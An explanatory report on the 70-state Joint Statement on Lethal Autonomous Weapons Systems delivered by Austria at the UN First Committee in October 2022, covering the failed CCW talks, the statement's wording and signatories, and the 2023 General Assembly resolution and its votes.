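# The 70-state joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly, October 2022

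## Why did Austria take autonomous weapons to the General Assembly in 2022?

The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt delivered the Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems on behalf of 70 states on 21 October 2022. He spoke in New York, in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which handles disarmament and international security. Until then governments had discussed these weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons. Kimball (2022), in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, counted more than eight years of inconclusive talks among the treaty's 125 parties. Those stalled talks explain why Austria took the issue to New York.

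### The weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy is an old and fairly simple example. A crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until it detects a radar signal, then dives into the source. The crew chooses the area and when to launch, but not which radar the Harpy attacks.

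States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. The Geneva negotiators came closest in their *Rolling text* (2025), which describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention, but this wording is provisional until they agree on everything else. UN talks call them lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, Bruun's yearbook chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reported that India, Israel and Russia insisted in 2021 on keeping the word "lethal". Most delegations wanted to drop it because a weapon that does not kill can still break the law.

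International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict and obliges attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants. Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in Geneva that this duty requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to a machine. It is also unclear who would be responsible for the deaths if a machine made a mistake. According to a United Nations paper on the subject, autonomous weapons also raise security concerns because they may make it easier to resort to force, and armed groups may want them. Gilles Carbonnier, the ICRC's vice-president, raised an ethical objection at a 2021 conference, where he called machines that target humans "death by algorithm" (Acheson and Pytlak, 2021, *Austria's conference on autonomous weapons offers bold support for a ban*).

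While others point to these dangers, the United States sees benefits in autonomous weapons. Its delegate told the UN Human Rights Council in October 2022 that precision-guided "smart" weapons had let American forces strike military targets with less risk to civilians, according to the council's *Summary record of the 42nd meeting* (2022). But a guided bomb whose target a person has picked is not an autonomous weapon, so the example is weaker support for autonomous weapons than it seems.

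### Geneva and the consensus rule

CCW parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that took over the discussions in 2017. The group is open to every party to the treaty, and international organisations and campaigners may attend. The *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* lists 73 participating parties.

The group works by consensus rather than by vote, so a single state can block a sentence in the report or the whole report. This suits military powers, because other states cannot outvote them. Supporters of a treaty also had a reason to accept the rule, because a protocol adopted in Geneva would have the consent of the countries that build the weapons.

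The talks had mainly produced a list of 11 Guiding Principles. The group agreed on ten in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, which the ICRC (2019) welcomed. Under the principles, IHL applies to these weapons, and humans remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles do not prohibit any weapon. France and Germany nonetheless presented the list elsewhere as a political declaration, as the British campaign organisation Article 36 (2019) recorded.

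The second product was the idea of a two-tier approach, which gained support during 2021. States would prohibit some autonomous weapon systems and regulate the rest. One early version, a French-German proposal, would have prohibited "fully" autonomous systems and regulated "partially" autonomous ones, but several delegations doubted that lawyers could distinguish the two. By the end of the year, according to Bruun, most delegations preferred to base regulation on how forces use a weapon, and a consensus seemed to be forming that states should prohibit systems that cannot be used in compliance with IHL.

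A government could accept the first tier, a ban on weapons that no one can use lawfully, without giving anything up, because using such weapons is already unlawful. The ICRC went further in May 2021, when it called for binding rules that included a ban on systems with unpredictable effects and on systems that target people. France, the Netherlands and Switzerland disputed the legal feasibility of its proposed limits on targets. Governments with quite different intentions could thus all use the phrase "two-tier approach", which made it useful for a joint statement, but their shared use of it was poor evidence that they agreed on a treaty.

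### The failure of December 2021

The CCW holds a review conference every five years, and the sixth, in December 2021, was the obvious occasion to write some of this down. The chair of the GGE, the Belgian ambassador Marc Pecsteen de Buytswerve, proposed a political declaration to be followed by work on an "instrument". India, Turkey and the United States called the draft declaration premature, and the United States also objected that the word "instrument" suggested a treaty. Russia opposed the whole plan and asked to renew the old mandate. The group ended its session on 8 December with only a few bare paragraphs, and the chair had to publish the substance as a summary in his own name.

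The review conference, on 13–17 December, did no better. Delegations worked out a compromise mandate behind closed doors that contained no authority to negotiate, as Ray Acheson of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom reported from the talks in *Multilateralism vs. consensus in the quest for a mandate* (2021). The group was to "consider proposals" for ten days in 2022, though most delegations had wanted 15 or 20. InDepthNews' *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, an eyewitness account of the last day, describes the Russian delegation repeating "our position has not changed" while the conference removed one passage after another. Sixteen states, including Austria, Germany and Brazil, protested in a joint statement that a state should use its veto "responsibly and seldom".

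Accounts differ on who was to blame. Many delegations named Russia as the main obstacle. The Japan Times (2021) put Japan and the United States first among the countries that had blocked binding rules, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, in *GGE pushes decisions to critical Review Conference*, listed the United States, the United Kingdom, India and Russia. These accounts are compatible because Russia blocked almost any substantive text, while a larger group, including several of Austria's later partners in New York, blocked treaty negotiations. Without Russia, the conference might have adopted a modest declaration, but it would have been very unlikely to open treaty talks.

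### 2022: ten proposals and an empty report

The GGE met again on 7 March 2022, eleven days after Russia invaded Ukraine. Most delegations condemned the invasion. Russia replied that sanctions had kept some of its experts from flying directly to Geneva, called this discrimination and demanded a postponement. Delegations spent two of the five days discussing whether the meeting could happen at all, according to Boulanin in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, the following year's chapter under the same title. The new chair, Flávio Soares Damico of Brazil, then made the meeting informal, which bypassed the rules of procedure and let delegations discuss the written proposals.

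There were ten of these by the summer, and they show where governments stood.

| Position | Who put it forward in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Legally binding instrument | Chile and Mexico; a group of 11 states with a draft protocol, among them Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria; the Non-Aligned Movement; a group of 23 states that included Austria |
| Two-tier approach, legal form left open | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden jointly; China separately |
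| Voluntary principles and good practices under existing IHL | Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly; the United Kingdom also separately |
| Existing IHL is enough | Russia |

The United States had spent much of 2021 promoting a non-binding code of conduct, and its 2022 paper took a similar approach. The head of its delegation repeatedly told the group that "form should follow function", meaning that states should agree on the limits before deciding whether to make them law. Treaty supporters answered that the CCW existed to write law. But the Americans also said that their proposal and a two-tier approach could be compatible, and Boulanin took this as a sign that the gap had narrowed. Russia was less flexible and would accept a manual or a compendium of existing law, but no new norms.

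In July Damico tabled a draft report that set out what the proposals had in common, with language on limits, human control or judgement, and state responsibility. Most delegations worked on it in good faith. Russia and Cuba, and to some extent India, criticised most of the text and spent much of their speaking time on formalities. Russia, with India's backing, also tried to exclude campaigners from the room. Acheson, who was there, wrote in *Denial cannot stop the reality of momentum* (2022) that Russia and India wanted only to renew the existing mandate, while most participants wanted new language and 20 days of meetings.

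The group adopted its report on the evening of 29 July, after deleting nearly all the substance. In *Road to nowhere* (2022), Acheson called the result "hollowed out". Acheson campaigns for a ban and was likely to be critical, but the official text supports this description. One paragraph lists five options, from binding instruments to "no further legal measures", without expressing a preference. The group's 2021 mandate was to "consider" proposals, and it now recommended a mandate to "intensify the consideration" of them.

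### Why not simply leave?

Chile, Mexico and Stop Killer Robots concluded that the Geneva talks would not produce a ban and that its supporters should pursue one elsewhere. Austria had experience with this approach. It had helped lead the efforts behind the treaties against anti-personnel mines (1997), cluster munitions (2008) and nuclear weapons (2017), all of which states negotiated outside the consensus forums. The United States, Russia and China have not joined any of the three treaties.

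Austria had already shown interest in a treaty on autonomous weapons. On 15–16 September 2021, its foreign ministry held an online conference, *Safeguarding Human Control over Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which it announced as a contribution to a successful outcome in the Group of Governmental Experts. In his opening remarks, the foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, went further and said he hoped for a first step in a longer process towards a treaty. He and New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, both recalled the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, though Twyford still wanted to give the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons every chance.

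If Austria had walked out of the CCW in 2022, it would have lost the support of many states it needed. France, India and the United States held that the CCW was the right place for the subject. Norway, the Netherlands and Germany agreed, and Article 36 wrote in *Continued CCW failure makes an alternative process on autonomous weapons more likely* that their insistence on this point seemed "increasingly desperate". These six governments would not have signed a call for a rival process, but they might well sign a text that praised the CCW talks in Geneva and asked for more.

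### A first attempt in the Human Rights Council

Two weeks before the New York statement, Austria and Panama brought the subject to the Human Rights Council, which, like the General Assembly, can decide by majority. Neither country was a council member, but on 7 October 2022 they introduced the text that became resolution 51/22, which the council adopted without a vote. The resolution asked the council's Advisory Committee to study how new military technologies affect human rights. The sponsors' draft, *Human rights implications of new and emerging technologies in the military domain* (2022), also called it imperative that "the human element remains central in the use of force".

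The debate showed that broad support would require concessions. Mexico regretted that the text no longer referred to "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners favour. Russia withdrew three amendments after the sponsors met some of its concerns, but still distanced itself from the consensus. India, Poland and the United Kingdom objected mainly to the venue, since the GGE was already dealing with these weapons. The United States joined the consensus but warned that this did not mean it accepted the language for use in other forums. It agreed that the human element was central to warfare, but did not regard it as a legal requirement.

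The complaint about venue carried less weight in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The joint statement used wording similar to the phrase about the human element, and this time the United States signed.

### The First Committee, and a speech instead of a resolution

Every UN member sits in the First Committee. It approves draft resolutions by majority vote and sends them to the full Assembly, so no state has the veto that Russia had used in Geneva. Stop Killer Robots had counted at least 41 states that raised autonomous weapons in the committee in 2019, but they had spoken separately or in their usual groups.

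The agenda of the committee's *16th meeting* (2022), held the day before Kmentt spoke, shows that delegations can also introduce draft resolutions during thematic debates. In principle, Austria could therefore have proposed a resolution instead of a joint statement. A resolution on this subject would not bind states, but it could order a report from the Secretary-General, call a meeting or put an item on the next year's agenda. It would also force every government that votes to take a side, and opponents could propose amendments or campaign for abstentions.

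A joint statement is a speech by one state on behalf of a named group. It is not put to a vote and has no legal force, so it cannot order any action. Its advantage in 2022 was that only states willing to join had a say in the text. Russia could neither block it nor water it down, and a cautious government could sign without starting a process it might later regret. In Boulanin's reading, the statement made clear that its immediate aim was not to open talks outside the CCW. The drawback was that the 70 signatures did not show how the other UN members would vote.

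Campaigners had been recommending a similar step for some time. Around the time of the 2021 review conference, the campaign group Article 36 argued that complaining about CCW procedure was pointless and that like-minded states should "build a collective voice". On 13 October 2022, Stop Killer Robots (2022) told the First Committee that over 70 states supported a binding instrument and urged governments not to become "complicit in the deadlock". Neither text shows that Austria took its plan from the campaign.

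### How the statement came together

Austria coordinated the text, but the published accounts do not document who wrote the first version, which governments asked for changes or who declined to sign. *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, gives the fullest description of the method. By its account, the drafters aimed for broad appeal and kept to common ground. They left open whether the outcome had to be a legal instrument and whether the CCW was the only way forward, the two questions that had divided the Geneva talks.

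Some of that common ground was public. On 12 October the Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, told the First Committee that his country remained engaged in the GGE, wanted further regulation and favoured an explicit prohibition of weapons that cannot comply with IHL, according to the published text of his speech (Kingdom of the Netherlands, 2022). The joint statement nine days later committed the Dutch to little they had not already supported.

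There is direct evidence that campaigners lobbied the British government. UNA-UK, a membership association that supports the UN and hosts the British coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote in *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action* that it and colleagues from the campaign had called on the government to join in the run-up to the speech. It is unclear whether this changed the government's position. The British delegate had told the Human Rights Council on 7 October that systems without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" were unacceptable to her government, so ministers could sign without changing policy.

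States seem to have kept signing the joint statement until late. New Zealand's speech of 21 October welcomed the statement, which Austria had delivered that day, but the text its Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade published has a placeholder for the number of states.

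## What did the statement say, and who joined it?

The final list had 70 states. Kmentt spoke on Friday, 21 October 2022, according to the UN library's entry for the meeting, *General Assembly official records, 77th session* (2022). Kimball gives both 21 and 22 October in the same article, but 22 October is a mistake. The UN's press service counted only 69 states in its summary of the day, *Enough Bullets Made Each Year to Kill 'Twice the Number of Planet's Inhabitants'*. It most likely left out Austria, although leaving out the State of Palestine, which is not a UN member, would give the same number.

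### What the 70 states agreed to

The *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) is about 600 words long, excluding the names. Kmentt began by saying that new technologies held "great promise" for human welfare and could "in certain circumstances" help to protect civilians in war. This was close to the American argument about smart bombs, and campaigners for a ban would be unlikely to open with it. He then listed humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns.

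Because of these concerns, the signatories saw an "urgent need" to understand the risks better and to adopt "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". The examples came from both sides of the Geneva talks, where the United States and five allies had proposed principles and good practices, while supporters of new rules wanted limitations and constraints. Since all four are only examples, a state that adopted nothing but good practices could claim to have done its part.

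The passage on the CCW is more positive than one would expect after two failed years. The signatories praised the "important work" done there, wanted the 11 Guiding Principles to keep guiding the expert group, and welcomed the proposals it had discussed. Their only complaint was that it had "proven difficult" to turn progress into concrete outcomes. They named no state and did not mention the consensus rule. This restraint was deliberate, or at least something they accepted, because the signatories included 14 of the 16 states that had protested against the misuse of the veto in December 2021.

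The statement then gives the two-tier approach as the main example of "convergence" in Geneva. Under this approach, states would prohibit systems that cannot be used in compliance with IHL and regulate other types. This is the text's only mention of a prohibition, and it describes past discussions. For future work, the signatories wanted to focus on a "normative and operational framework", a phrase from the expert group's mandate, for "regulating, where appropriate and necessary, autonomous weapons including through internationally agreed rules and limits". Campaigners tended to read the two passages as one. According to the summary in Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems at UN General Assembly*, the signatories emphasised the need for rules and limits "including a combination of prohibitions and regulations".

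The signatories acknowledged that states may understand terms like "human judgement, control or involvement" differently. They noted a recognition, "shared by many", that the human element must remain central in the use of force. They themselves stressed the "necessity for human beings to exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement", so that any use of weapons complies with international law and humans remain accountable.

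In the remaining paragraphs, the signatories welcomed two planned conferences, one Dutch, on responsible military uses of artificial intelligence, and one Costa Rican, on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons, but only as ways to "deepen our understanding". They asked the Secretary-General to urge states towards an outcome in the Geneva expert group. They also thanked the Red Cross, UN researchers, campaigners and "the tech community" for their contributions, three months after Russia had tried to keep campaigners out of the room. The statement mentions human rights only here, as one of the subjects on which these groups contribute, although Austria had just got a resolution on that subject through the Human Rights Council.

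At the end, the signatories urged the CCW parties, "together with all UN Member States, to intensify consideration of this issue", and committed themselves to stronger efforts. The expert group had agreed on nearly the same wording in July. The new part was the phrase about all UN members, which gave countries outside the CCW a role. Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, explained that Austria cared about this because many countries are not parties to the CCW or cannot afford to follow its meetings, and because the Geneva talks concentrate on IHL and neglect proliferation and the risk of escalation.

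### One text, two readings

Governments that disagreed about a treaty could sign the same text because its key phrases were compatible with both positions. The readings in this table are based on what the two camps had argued in Geneva and New York.

| Phrase | How a state that wanted a treaty could read it | How a state that opposed one could read it |
|---|---|---|
| "prohibition of autonomous weapon systems that cannot be used in compliance with IHL" | A new rule that bans a class of weapons by name | A reminder of what existing law already forbids |
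| "control, judgement and involvement" | Three requirements, all of which apply to every use of force | Three words for the same flexible idea, from which each state can choose |
| "where appropriate and necessary" | A qualification for the weapons that states regulate instead of banning | Permission to conclude that no new rule is necessary |
| "internationally agreed rules and limits" | A treaty or a CCW protocol | A code of conduct or political declaration, which states also agree internationally |

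Each of the three nouns in the second row had supporters. Campaigners favour "control", the United States prefers "judgement", and the British delegate had used the word "involvement" in the Human Rights Council two weeks earlier. Listing all three avoided a choice between them. The word "appropriate" before them does not specify how much of each a commander needs.

On 20 October, the American delegate, Mr. Butera, aligned his country with the statement that Austria was to deliver the next day, according to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 16th meeting* (2022). In the same speech he said that human control was "not a legal requirement as such", only "one means" of complying with IHL. The signatories had written of a "necessity", which sounds stronger, but they tied it to the purpose of complying with the law, so an American lawyer could treat it as practical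 advice about how to stay within existing rules.

Some treaty supporters, by contrast, overstated what the text said. UNA-UK, welcoming the British signature, described the statement's two-tier approach as based on a "legally binding prohibition", although the words "legally binding" do not appear in the statement.

Treaty supporters have the stronger case on human control, since the signatories wrote "and" rather than "or" and called all of it a necessity. But the cautious reading fits better on future rules, because "where appropriate and necessary" modifies "regulating" and so qualifies everything that follows, including the internationally agreed rules and limits.

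### What is missing

The signatories did not call for a treaty or any negotiations. They set no deadline for the Geneva talks and proposed no other forum if those talks failed. They also did not define the weapons. They used "autonomous weapon systems", "autonomous weapons", "autonomy in weapon systems" and the official "lethal autonomous weapons systems" without saying whether these terms meant the same thing, and so avoided the old dispute over the word "lethal".

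Other omissions are less obvious. The statement doesn't mention targets, although the ICRC had asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and several Latin American governments supported one. It also doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control". The signatories made no promises about their own arsenals, even though Kimball pointed out that several major powers were already developing, and in some cases fielding, autonomous aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels.

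Austria seems to have wanted a sharper text. In his national speech on 20 October, Kmentt warned against "a crossing of the line" and against letting the use of force slip from human hands, but he repeated neither warning when he spoke for 70 states the next day.

### The list

Sixty-nine of the UN's 193 members, a little over a third, joined the statement, along with the State of Palestine, which has observer status. All of the G7 joined, as did three of the five permanent members of the Security Council (France, the United Kingdom and the United States), 26 of the 27 EU states (all but Poland) and 27 of the 30 countries then in NATO (all but North Macedonia, Poland and Türkiye).

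The list was cross-regional, but the regions were very unevenly represented. Counting Cyprus and Georgia as European, 37 of the 70 signatories were in Europe, 15 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and eight in Asia. Four of Africa's 54 UN members signed: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and Sierra Leone. The Philippines was the only signatory from Southeast Asia, and Lebanon and Palestine were the only Arab signatories.

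The signatories included states that had submitted politically different proposals in Geneva that year, as listed by Boulanin. All six governments behind the voluntary principles and good practices signed, as did every European government behind the joint two-tier paper. Nine of the 11 states that had submitted a draft treaty protocol signed. So did Chile and Mexico, which had proposed their own elements for a treaty. Venezuela, which had submitted the Non-Aligned Movement's paper, signed alongside the United States.

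Nigeria and Panama were the only sponsors of the draft protocol that did not join the statement. Panama's absence is odd because it had just introduced the Human Rights Council resolution with Austria. It may have missed the deadline for joining, but no published account explains its absence.

### Who stayed out

Russia, China, India, Israel, Türkiye, Brazil, South Africa, Pakistan, Poland and Ukraine did not sign. Some of these states wanted less than the statement offered, but others wanted considerably more, so they were not all opponents.

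Russia plainly wanted less than the statement called for. Its delegate told the committee on 20 October that existing international law was "sufficient and fully applicable" to these weapons, and he praised the "meaningful conclusions" of the expert group's report, which had been stripped of substance. Russia could not have joined a statement that declared an urgent need for rules and measures. India objected to the sequence, and its delegate said on 21 October that states had to develop a common understanding of the concepts before taking decisive steps. Israel had sided with Russia and India in the dispute over the word "lethal". China had its own two-tier proposal in Geneva and might have found much of the statement acceptable, but in New York its delegate said only that China took part constructively in the talks.

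Pakistan did not sign the statement and asked for much more than the 70 states did. Its delegate, Mr. Hashmi, called for the "immediate commencement of negotiations" to regulate the production, deployment and use of autonomous weapons. Bangladesh and Algeria also wanted binding rules and did not sign. The Indonesian delegate, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, said that the movement's members that were parties to the CCW had agreed on an "urgent need to pursue a legally binding instrument". South Africa endorsed that speech and did not mention autonomous weapons in its own.

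Governments like these may have seen the joint statement as a step backwards, since they had already endorsed a treaty through the Movement. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Peru also belong to the Movement and signed the statement.

Brazil's absence is the most surprising. On 21 October its delegate called for regulation that recognised the "centrality of human control", which goes at least as far as the joint statement, and Brazil had protested alongside Austria in December 2021. A plausible guess is that the government wanted to appear neutral because a Brazilian diplomat was chairing the expert group in Geneva.

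Poland's absence is almost as hard to explain by disagreement with the statement's content. On 20 October the EU's representative, speaking for all 27 members including Poland, said that human beings must decide on the use of lethal force and "exert control over the weapons systems they use". But Poland had complained in the Human Rights Council that the subject belonged in Geneva, and it may have had the same objection to raising it in New York. Ukraine's delegate devoted his speech to Russia's use of Iranian drones against power stations and homes, and Türkiye's spoke mainly about small arms. The UN's summary condenses each speech to a paragraph, so they may have said more, but neither Ukraine nor Türkiye seems to have treated autonomous weapons as a priority that week.

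### What the signatories said in their own names

The committee heard national speeches on conventional weapons on 20 and 21 October. In those speeches, the signatories disagreed about most of the issues the joint statement had left open.

New Zealand's delegate said legally binding rules were among the most pressing tasks. Guatemala's delegate wanted a legally binding instrument to regulate the use of new technology in weapons, and Peru's asked for an urgent "legal and political response". The Philippine delegate went furthest, calling on all CCW parties to support negotiations on the draft protocol that his country had submitted with others. Sri Lanka's request for "internationally agreed regulations and limitations" was closest to the joint statement's language.

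Spain, Japan and South Korea were among the more cautious states. Spain's delegate called the CCW the right framework for autonomous weapons. Japan also praised it, as did South Korea, which said it balanced security concerns with humanitarian ones. The Netherlands took a middle position. Its ambassador considered the CCW appropriate "now and in the future" but stressed "the need for concrete results", according to the speech published by the Kingdom of the Netherlands.

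France treated joining the statement as a way to support the Geneva talks. Its delegate, Ms. Petit, said that the expert group in Geneva had undeniably made progress and that France "therefore" associated itself with the Austrian statement. She then asked for more intensive work within the CCW.

The United States was even more guarded. Butera called the paper on principles and good practices "the best path forward" and said further work should identify "whether there is a need" for additional standards. This is hard to reconcile with the "urgent need" for rules and measures in the statement his government had just joined. The two positions are consistent only if "measures" can mean good practices under existing law, which the wording allows.

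States that favored the two-tier approach disagreed on what the prohibited tier should contain. The joint statement and the Dutch speech refer to weapons that no one can use in accordance with IHL. Germany's delegate, Mr. Göbel, described the prohibited tier as weapons that operate "completely outside human control". A weapon that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians but operates under close human supervision would be prohibited under the IHL test but not under Germany's.

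### Did broad wording buy the numbers?

Campaigners were pleased with the statement, although it did not call for a treaty. Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote on 15 November that its significance lay "more in the political dynamics" than in the detailed wording. Austria spoke for a group that included both advocates of a legal instrument and many NATO states that had until then avoided supporting one. He thought this overcame some of the bloc behaviour that had become normal in the CCW. Stop Killer Robots made the same argument and called the text the largest cross-regional group statement ever made in UN discussions on the subject. Ray Acheson (2022) wrote in an editorial in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 20, No. 4* that it was important that "so many diverse states" could agree on the concerns and were willing to work together.

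The Austrian group was the largest only if one leaves out standing blocs such as the Non-Aligned Movement, which has about 120 members and made a stronger demand in its speech the previous day. Leaving them out is fair, because bloc members often support a common text out of routine, while each of the 70 governments had to decide specifically to join this statement.

The statement arguably drew so many signatories because it required little of them. Moyes partly concedes this when he notes that the drafters avoided the contentious issues. The speeches that week also support this view, since they show no sign that signing changed any government's policy. The United States repeated on 20 October the position on human control that it had taken in the Human Rights Council two weeks before, and France and Spain still wanted the work to stay in Geneva.

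Still, the text had enough substance to conflict with Russia's stated position. The United States also had to shift its position somewhat to sign. In December 2021 it had objected even to the word "instrument", and it now accepted "internationally agreed rules and limits" as something to work on. The shift was small, because American delegates had already said in July that their own proposal and a two-tier approach were compatible.

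Kimball concluded that the statement indicated growing concern among key states and growing support for rules of some kind, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France continued to back the expert group. Moyes celebrated the signatures and went further, arguing that the CCW could no longer produce a meaningful formal outcome and that in 2023 states should choose between a free-standing treaty process and negotiations under a UN mandate. Kimball's more moderate conclusion fits the evidence better, because several of the governments that signed had just told the First Committee that they wanted neither option.

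## How did the statement lead to the first General Assembly resolution in 2023?

The CCW parties held their annual meeting in Geneva on 16–18 November 2022, less than four weeks after Kmentt's speech. They decided that the Group of Governmental Experts would continue in 2023, according to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023) on the following year's meeting. The group was to intensify its work on possible measures, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2023*. The experts had recommended nearly the same thing in July, before the joint statement, so the statement had no visible effect on the decision.

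The CCW's parties spent little time on the experts' report. At their three-day meeting, a handful of states proposed "largely irrelevant amendments" and nobody discussed the substance, according to Stop Killer Robots' *States adopt vacuous CCW report on killer robots*. The advocacy group Article 36 wanted the 70 states to use the 2023 sessions in Geneva to agree on the content of new rules, and to use meetings elsewhere to build confidence that a treaty was possible.

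### Two conferences in February 2023

The two conferences that the joint statement had welcomed took place within ten days of each other. The Netherlands held its summit on military artificial intelligence in The Hague on 15–16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-organiser.

Costa Rica wanted to move towards a treaty, and it hosted a conference in San José on 23–24 February. Shortly beforehand, its vice-minister for multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, told a meeting of campaigners that "we cannot wait any longer" for a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). Harvard International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* calls the conference the first regional intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons.

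The conference ended with the Belén Communiqué, in which 33 Latin American and Caribbean states promised to work together for the "urgent negotiation of an international legally binding instrument". According to Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward*, 29 states from the region took part, so at least four endorsed the text without attending. The Harvard International Human Rights Clinic reported that another 13 states attended as observers.

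Only 15 Latin American and Caribbean states had joined the Austrian statement, which did not mention a treaty, but four months later more than twice as many committed themselves to a treaty in a communiqué. Article 36's *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* concedes that the communiqué set out no roadmap, but argues that it made political work outside the CCW normal and brought in Caribbean states that have no seat there. The Future of Life Institute (2023), an advocacy group, wrote more bluntly that the conference was "gradually sidelining" the CCW.

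Two smaller conferences followed, in Luxembourg in April and in Trinidad and Tobago in September.

### A better year in Geneva, and a deadline

The expert group made more progress in 2023 than in 2022. In March, the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom submitted draft articles on how IHL applies to autonomous weapons. In May, the group adopted a report that kept some substance. The Japanese delegate later summarised its main result as a rule that states must not use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance with international humanitarian law".

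Delegations disagreed about how much the group had achieved. Brazil, which had chaired it, spoke of a consensus on combining prohibitions and regulations, and called this "no small achievement" in the international climate of the time. Egypt called the progress "quite minimal". Egypt's assessment was more accurate about the law, since the group had only restated an existing rule, but even this was an advance after the empty report of 2022.

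In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres's policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* recommended that states conclude a legally binding instrument by 2026. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law, and it would regulate the others. Guterres was proposing the two-tier approach as a treaty with a deadline, neither of which the 70 states had been able to offer.

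On 5 October, Guterres repeated the 2026 target in a joint appeal with the president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger. She had already supported the Costa Rican meeting in *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference* (Spoljaric Egger, 2023), which said that the meeting encouraged the ICRC and warned that unconstrained use of autonomous weapons risked a loss of control over the use of force.

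### Draft L.56

Austria submitted its draft resolution, L.56, on 11 October 2023, six days after the appeal, and other states co-sponsored it. The Turkish delegate later thanked the sponsors for amendments that emphasised the role of the CCW. Since the UN's list of drafts shows no revised version of L.56, Austria probably made these concessions before it submitted the text.

The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is two pages long. In the preamble, the Assembly affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, IHL and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. It expresses concern about an arms race, proliferation, including to armed groups, and a lower threshold for conflict. In the first of four operative paragraphs, the Assembly stresses an "urgent need" to address the concerns these weapons raise, "in particular through" the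 expert group in Geneva. In the second, it asks the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and report on them in 2024. In the third, it asks him to invite views from the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry as well, and in the fourth, it puts the subject on the agenda of its next session.

Austria reused parts of the 2022 statement almost word for word in the 2023 resolution, including the passage on the "great promise" of new technologies and the list of five kinds of concern. Elsewhere the two texts differ considerably.

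| Subject | Joint statement, 2022 | Resolution, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What is urgent | To understand the risks and adopt "appropriate rules and measures" | To address "the challenges and concerns" |
| Two-tier approach | The main example of convergence in Geneva | Absent |
| Human control | A "necessity" | A topic on which the Secretary-General collects views |
| Human rights | A subject to which outside groups contribute | A body of law that applies to these weapons |
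| Next step | All UN members "intensify consideration" | A report and an agenda item in 2024 |

The resolution is weaker than the statement on the content of future rules. Neither text calls for a treaty or defines the weapons, but the resolution also omits the statement's phrase "internationally agreed rules and limits". Austria left out the 2026 target too, although the resolution recognises the Secretary-General's "efforts" under the New Agenda for Peace. The resolution did, however, start a process. Austria now needed the votes of as many UN members as possible, so it made sense to ask them for a procedure and leave the substance for later.

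### The vote of 1 November 2023

The First Committee approved L.56 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the verbatim record, the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained. None of these 13 states had joined the statement in 2022. Poland and Ukraine, which had also not joined it, voted in favour, as did Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa.

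Before the final vote, the committee held 11 votes on individual paragraphs. The table gives five of them, with the full Assembly's December results, from the United Nations' *First Committee list of draft proposals for the 78th session* (2023). The figures are votes for, against and abstentions.

| Provision | Committee, 1 November | Assembly, 22 December |
|---|---|---|
| International law applies, including human rights law | 148–1–12 | 139–1–12 |
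| Note of the Human Rights Council's 2022 resolution | 148–5–8 | 137–5–9 |
| Request for the Secretary-General's report | 150–0–16 | 139–0–14 |
| Invitation to the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and industry | 152–3–9 | 139–3–10 |
| Agenda item for 2024 | 154–3–9 | 140–3–10 |
| Whole text | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |

No state voted against the request for a report, the resolution's main instruction. Russia abstained on it but voted against the invitation to outside groups, the new agenda item and two paragraphs of the preamble. India voted against the resolution as a whole but not against any of its four operative paragraphs. In the preamble, India cast the only vote against the paragraph on international law. It also opposed the one on global security because states had not agreed on concepts such as "regional stability".

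The request for a report nonetheless drew the most abstentions, including those of Lesotho and Namibia, which had joined the statement in 2022. Neither explained its abstention. South Africa also abstained, and its delegate argued that CCW parties had already given their views in Geneva, that the committee should respect that process, and that the report would be expensive. South Africa still voted for the whole text because the subject had needed proper attention "for some years now".

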